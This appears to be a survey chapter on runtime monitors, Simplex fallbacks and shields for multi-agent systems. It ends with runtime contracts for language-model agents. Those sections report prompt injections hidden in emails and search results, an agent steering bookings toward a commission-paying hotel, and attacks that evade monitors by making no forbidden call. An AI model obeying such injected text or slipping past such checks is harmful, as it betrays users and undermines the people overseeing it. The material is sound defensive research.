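Programs that run alongside the agents need neither access to a counterpart's network nor a new proof after each retraining, because they deal with its actions instead of its weights. Three such devices are in use:

| Device | What it does | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Reports when an assumption has failed | A correct report, but no protection |
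| Fallback | Takes control after the report | Safety from then on, if the situation can still be saved |
| Shield | Blocks actions before an agent takes them | Safety throughout, if the model is right and every agent that needs a shield has one |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes a similar distinction. It notes that detection alone can't prevent harm and that a safe stop doesn't finish the task. A single fault can also disable several devices. If the monitor and the fallback use the same camera, mud on the lens disables both.

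### Which assumptions a monitor can check

A monitor for a safety property can be a small program. To check that "vehicle 2 never goes twice in a row", it needs only three states: "vehicle 2 has just waited", "vehicle 2 has just gone" and "rule broken". It updates its state after every round, so it detects a violation in the round it happens.

Other assumptions allow different reports:

| Assumption about vehicle 2 | Can a monitor report a breach? | Can it confirm the assumption? |
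|---|---|---|
| It never goes twice in a row | Yes, in the same round | Never |
| It eventually goes | Never | Yes, when it goes |
| It goes infinitely often | Never | Never |
| It goes within ten rounds | Yes, after round 10 | Yes, when it goes |

The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) give the standard definition, under which a property is monitorable if every finite beginning of a run has some finite continuation that settles whether the property holds. "It goes infinitely often" is not monitorable, because no finite run settles it. "It eventually goes" is monitorable, although no monitor can ever report its breach. Monitorability is therefore not enough for an engineer who relies on an assumption, because the monitor must also be able to detect a breach.

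Adding a deadline solves this problem for liveness assumptions, but it also produces false alarms. For example, if vehicle 2 goes in round 11, it satisfies the original assumption but violates the one with the deadline.

Checking an assumption about frequency requires statistics. Suppose the assumption is that vehicle 2 breaks its rule in at most 0.1% of rounds. A single breach doesn't show that this is false. Two breaches in the first 100 rounds are good evidence against it, because they would occur at most about 0.5% of the time if the assumption held and errors were independent, but they don't refute it.

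### Why a monitor can't check rationality by itself

If vehicle 2's goal is unknown, no finite record of its behaviour can refute the assumption that it is rational. Every record fits a payoff function that assigns 1 to the action vehicle 2 took at each point and 0 to any other action. Under that function, vehicle 2 acted optimally in every round, even if it crashed each time.

If a monitor has access to an agent's goal, a single action can be enough to detect a dominated choice. For example, a bidder who values an item at $30 and bids $27 in a second-price auction has made a dominated bid. Without the bidder's value, the monitor can't detect this, because $27 is the right bid for someone who values the item at $27.

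Even when the payoffs are known, monitoring can't always show whether a driver is rational. At the crossing, going is the best reply to a vehicle that is going to wait, so a crash may happen because a rational driver predicted wrongly. Observed actions can't strictly rule out the symmetric equilibrium either. If a vehicle goes with probability 2/13, going ten times in a row is very unlikely, at about seven in a billion, but still possible.

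The payoffs and a finished record determine past regret exactly, but a guarantee about future rounds depends on vehicle 2's expected regret, which a finite sample only estimates. At the crossing, the change in vehicle 2's payoff from switching to a fixed action has a range of 13 points. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 25,000 independent rounds are enough to show with 95% confidence that expected regret is at most 0.1 above the measured figure.

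### When an alarm comes in time

Let W be the set of situations from which vehicle 1 has a strategy that stays safe whatever the others do. Suppose vehicle 1 starts in W and a monitor reports any breach before vehicle 1's next move. Vehicle 1 stays safe if it follows this rule:

> Take an action only if every possible reply, including replies that the assumption forbids, leads to a situation in W.

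When the breach occurs, vehicle 1 is still in W, so the fallback can use the worst-case strategy available there. If the alarm is several steps late, every situation that could arise during the delay must also be in W.

The normal strategy, the monitor and the fallback together are then safe against every counterpart, so they form a winning strategy for the safety property. Monitoring therefore can't provide this guarantee where no winning strategy exists. It lets vehicle 1 use the assumption to make progress, so that the vehicle needs to act cautiously only when the assumption fails.

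Engineers have long used this idea in the Simplex architecture, which lets an unverified controller run until a switch hands control to a verified one. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the verified controller can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. Designers commonly make the switch before the system reaches the edge of the set of recoverable states, with a margin based on how far the system can move in one time step.

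A monitor does not help in a single play of the crossing game. If vehicle 1 goes on the assumption that vehicle 2 will wait, and vehicle 2 also goes, the breach and the crash happen at the same moment. The rule above allows vehicle 1 only to wait, as it would without a monitor. Over many rounds, a monitor could limit the damage to one crash by making vehicle 1 wait forever afterwards, but that crash would already have violated "never both go".

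### An approach step with room to brake

The result changes if the vehicles need two steps to cross. In the first step, each vehicle rolls towards the crossing or holds back, then sees what the other did. In the second, a vehicle that rolled forward can enter or brake, while one that held back is too far away to enter. A vehicle that enters clears the crossing by the end of that step.

Vehicle 1 now rolls forward on the assumption that vehicle 2 will hold back:

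| What the monitor sees | Vehicle 1's second move | What vehicle 2 can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 2 held back | Enters | Nothing that causes a crash, because it is too far away |
| Vehicle 2 rolled forward | Brakes | Cross alone or brake |

Vehicle 1 gets across whenever vehicle 2 yields, and they never crash even if vehicle 2 is hostile. "Always wait" was just as safe but never got vehicle 1 across. The proof doesn't depend on vehicle 2's training or goals, but it requires the model to describe both vehicles' physical limits correctly.

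On a real road, the monitor's delay uses up part of the braking distance. A vehicle with speed v, braking deceleration b and an alarm delay of t needs

vt + v²/(2b)

to stop. At 10 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a delay of half a second, that is 15 metres. On ice, with a deceleration of 1 m/s², it is 55 metres. An alarm planned for the dry road would come 40 metres too late. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) accordingly recommends that engineers specify a required response and a deadline for every condition they monitor, along with the signal, its update rate and the threshold for an alarm.

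Too much caution is also a problem. If the engineer can prove only that 25 metres are enough, vehicle 1 has to give way in many encounters where it could have continued. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for mobile robots with a system that switches between several verified backup controllers. In the paper's tests, a network trained by imitation did the normal driving, and the system stayed safe despite deliberately introduced faults.

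The backup needn't be verified in advance if a program can check its plan as the system runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that such checks can keep a system safe even when both controllers are unverified. In one of its case studies, neural networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. At the crossing, such a check would have to cover every move vehicle 2 could still make.

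### After the fallback

If both vehicles use the approach strategy, both may roll forward, see each other and brake. They can repeat this forever without violating the safety property, much as the Waymo and the Tesla did in Austin. A fallback can also violate an assumption that another agent relies on. If vehicle 1 brakes hard, the driver behind may hit it because they assumed that nobody would stop suddenly there.

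A system therefore needs a way to return from its fallback to normal operation. Bloem and colleagues describe a method that adds recovery transitions to a synthesized controller. After the environment violates an assumption, these transitions lead to states from which the controller can still meet its whole specification if the environment starts satisfying the assumption again.

The agents can also negotiate a new assumption. *Towards Explanation-based Distributed Goal Satisfaction* (Reinecke and Schupp, 2026) gives an example in which a wind turbine takes 30% of the wind from the turbine behind it. The rear turbine produces 4.76 units of power, below its target of 6 to 7. It calculates that it could meet the target if it lost at most 2/17 of its wind, or about 12%, and sends this range to the front turbine. The front turbine then offers a value within the range or refuses.

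Reinecke and Schupp also tested a chain of a turbine, a controller and a household. When the wind dropped to half its earlier speed, the household switched off one appliance and all three components met their targets. When the wind dropped further, the household refused to switch off another because it had to keep at least two of its three appliances running. The method requires each component to have an exact model of how the others' settings affect it. The components must also understand the messages, which ordinary training wouldn't teach a robotaxi to do.

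### Shields

A shield prevents unsafe actions, so no recovery is needed. In every situation, it gives the agent a set of permitted actions, called a mask, and the agent's network can select any action in it. To compute the masks, a program starts with the set of situations that violate the safety property. It adds every situation from which the agent can't guarantee that it will avoid the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. The masks then exclude every action that might lead into the final set.

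A shield sets the probability of each blocked action to exactly zero, even when the network samples its actions with softmax, so a guarantee that something never happens can hold over an infinite run.

At the crossing, a shield that must guarantee safety whatever vehicle 2 does permits vehicle 1 only to wait. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates the problem with a two-agent game that has the same safe outcomes. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, only (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team's reward is highest at (1, 0), which corresponds to vehicle 1 going while vehicle 2 waits.

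A central shield that controls both agents can permit all three safe combinations. Separate masks can't, because each agent may take any action in its own mask, so every combination of permitted actions has to be safe:

| Vehicle 1's mask | Vehicle 2's mask | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Go, wait | Go, wait | Unsafe, because both may go |
| Wait | Wait | Safe, but neither crosses |
| Go, wait | Wait | Safe, and vehicle 1 can cross |

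Masks computed for each vehicle in isolation give the second row and exclude the best outcome. The third row is possible if vehicle 2 commits to waiting and vehicle 1's shield can rely on that commitment.

### Certifying all the promises together

Adalat and colleagues write such commitments as a contract with one safety rule for each agent. The agents may rely on one another's rules, because a program checks the whole contract at once:

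1. It checks that the rules together imply the common safety property.
2. It turns each rule into a monitor like the one described above, and adds the monitors' states to the model of the game.
3. It removes every situation in which a rule is already broken. It also removes those for which no set of masks, with at least one action per agent, keeps every possible next situation among the ones that remain. It repeats this step until nothing changes.
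4. If the starting situation is still there, the contract passes, and each agent receives its own masks.

The agents then don't need to communicate while acting, provided each can work out its current mask from what it observes. Every permitted combination of actions leads to another situation that survived step 3, so by induction the safety property always holds.

A contract can also give both vehicles a turn. If vehicle 1 may go only in odd rounds and vehicle 2 only in even rounds, the third row of the table applies in odd rounds and its mirror image in even rounds. The shields still don't force either vehicle to cross, since a vehicle that always waits stays within its masks.

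The program builds a library of certified contracts before training. During training, a selection algorithm tries them and increasingly uses those under which the team earns more reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, because changing them mid-episode could cause a breach, as a software update during a run can.

Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six cooperative tasks. In three of them, no set of independently computed masks could enforce the chosen safety property. In one of these three, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through. The safety property is that the runner must always have a way back. Independent masks have to keep the runner away from the doors, because the other two agents might step off their plates. The certified contract makes those two agents stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal.

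In the other three tasks, independent masks worked, but agents using contracts earned more reward and came close to the results of a shielded learner that controlled all the agents centrally. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields, not counting the time to build the library of contracts, which can be long. In a task with a line of cars, the program examined 12,001 candidate contracts and certified 22.

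An earlier method, from *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024), avoids circular dependencies by ordering the agents and letting each rely only on the guarantees of agents earlier in the order. In the paper's main example, cars drive in a line, and each must keep a safe distance from the car in front. No car can stop the one behind from hitting it, so its shield assumes that the car behind has a shield that prevents this. The rearmost car comes first in the order and relies on no other car's guarantees.

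For three cars and a reduced range of distances, Brorholt and colleagues computed separate shields in 3 seconds and a central shield in 78 minutes. They then computed a shield for the full range in 6.5 seconds and used it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. They observed no safety violations while evaluating the trained cars.

The ordered method can also solve the two-by-two game if vehicle 2 promises to wait and vehicle 1 relies on that promise. Checking the contract as a whole matters when no agent can guarantee its promise without relying on another agent's. Suppose two cranes carry a beam and each promises to keep its own end level. Neither can keep this promise if the other drops its end, so an ordered proof has no starting point. A program can still find masks that keep both ends level.

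### Every participant needs a shield

Brorholt and colleagues point out that, unlike the agents in rational verification, learned agents "do not always act optimally". With a correct shield, this doesn't affect safety, because the proof covers every policy that chooses only from the actions the masks allow. The proof still holds if the network has the wrong goal, a bias against white cars or a weakness like KataGo's, and even if its owner retrains it every night.

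The guarantee from contract-based shields lapses if one participant has no shield. Suppose vehicle 1's mask permits "go" because vehicle 2's contract requires it to wait, and another company's unshielded car then arrives in vehicle 2's place. Vehicle 1's shield still permits "go", and the two cars may crash even though the shield works as designed. A mask that permits only "wait" would have prevented the crash, because it doesn't depend on what the other car does. Contract-based shields allow more useful behaviour than worst-case shields, but their guarantees hold with fewer counterparts.

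Combining the devices can restore the protection. With an approach step, vehicle 1 can use the contract to decide when to roll forward and a monitor to decide when to brake. If the unshielded car rolls forward out of turn, vehicle 1 still has room to stop. The contract then affects only how often vehicle 1 crosses, and safety depends on the worst-case strategy.

### Runtime contracts for language-model agents

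Language-model agents act mostly through tool calls, such as a request to a payment system, and a program can check each call before it runs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that does this. Each of its contracts has an assumption about the agent's environment, which includes other agents, and a guarantee about the agent's own calls. For example, if a policy service supplies valid authorisations, the agent must issue refunds only after approval and within the authorised limit.

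ContrAgent reports failed assumptions separately from broken guarantees. When one agent passes work to another, this helps show whether the second agent made a mistake or received bad input. A requirement such as "send a confirmation after every refund" stays pending until the agent sends one. If the session ends first, the requirement has failed, whereas in an endless run it could stay pending forever.

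Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven areas, such as banking and hotels, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, as the agent. Success means completing a task that the rules permit, and safety means refusing one that they forbid:

| Method | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
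| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, safety fell to 45% when the rules were only in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent, as one would expect from a guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy. Success did depend on the policy and fell from 90% to 68%.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks in which text hidden in an email or a search result tried to redirect the agent. Across 22 language models, ContrAgent reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. A version with rules learned from the recorded attacks reduced it to 1.7%, but it was tested on those same attacks, so that figure doesn't show how it would handle new ones. Because the attacks were replayed, the agent also couldn't try another route after a call was blocked.

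### A proof for every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to prove that each tool call respects the contract. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls all its tools.

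For each call, the Airlock itself generates the statement that the agent must prove. It says that everything the tool might do satisfies the contract in every situation consistent with what the agent can see. The agent must also show that the tool's model covers the call. Without this condition, a call with no modelled outcomes would pass automatically, just as any strategy succeeds against an empty covered set.

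The agency's agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, the Airlock returns the recorded 5. Later, a malicious email asks for the passport, and the Airlock rejects the resulting call too. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the commission or the attack, because neither call has a valid proof.

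A contract can also be breached because a deadline passes while the agent is still working on a proof. The Airlock therefore runs a control step between calls. It waits only if another waiting period can't cause a breach, and otherwise corrects the problem or ends the contract. For instance, if the family is due a refund by day 30, the Airlock has to start the refund early enough to complete it by then. The braking distance at the crossing involves the same timing condition.

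Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every moment from its start until it closes, for any agent and any sequence of calls. They assume that:

- the proof checker is sound,
- the tools' models include everything that can happen during a call,
- the control step starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it in one, and
- the Airlock runs as specified.

None of these assumptions concerns the agent's goals or competence. But the proof covers hotels, visa offices and other agents outside the Airlock only to the extent that the tools' models do. The paper develops the method for one agent under one contract.

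### Keeping a contract and being safe

A contract refers to what programs can observe, which may differ from what happens. If the model of the booking tool assumes that hotels never charge more than the agreed amount, and one hotel does, the family can exceed its budget even though the agent has a valid proof for every call. The contract also treats the hotel ratings, which come from a language model with a fixed prompt, as correct, so a bad hotel with good photographs may qualify.

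An agent can also do harm without making a forbidden call. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others put harmful content in its written reply. The remaining 18% used calls whose details were all legitimate. In another test, ContrAgent caught about 75% of the violations in recorded runs where agents had broken customer-service rules. Reading the calls more accurately hardly changed this figure, because most misses came from gaps in the contracts.

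Breaking a contract can be harmless too. In a benchmark of customer-service conversations with four attempts per task, Claude 3.7, a 2025 model, failed or broke a rule at least once on every task. Most of these failures came from violating a ban on writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 19% to 59% of tasks in all four attempts with no violations, depending on the area.

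Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, measured what happens when nobody has written a check for a failure. The study compared two rules for deciding whether a coding agent may change a file. One adds up risk signals and blocks the change if the total is too high, and the other blocks it if any required check fails. With its original weights, the scoring rule let through 56 of 63 constructed failures. After its weights were tuned in hindsight, it made the same decisions as the required-check rule. On new cases written by another company's model, which hadn't seen the checks, both rules let through 35 of 79 failures, because neither could block a problem that no check covered.
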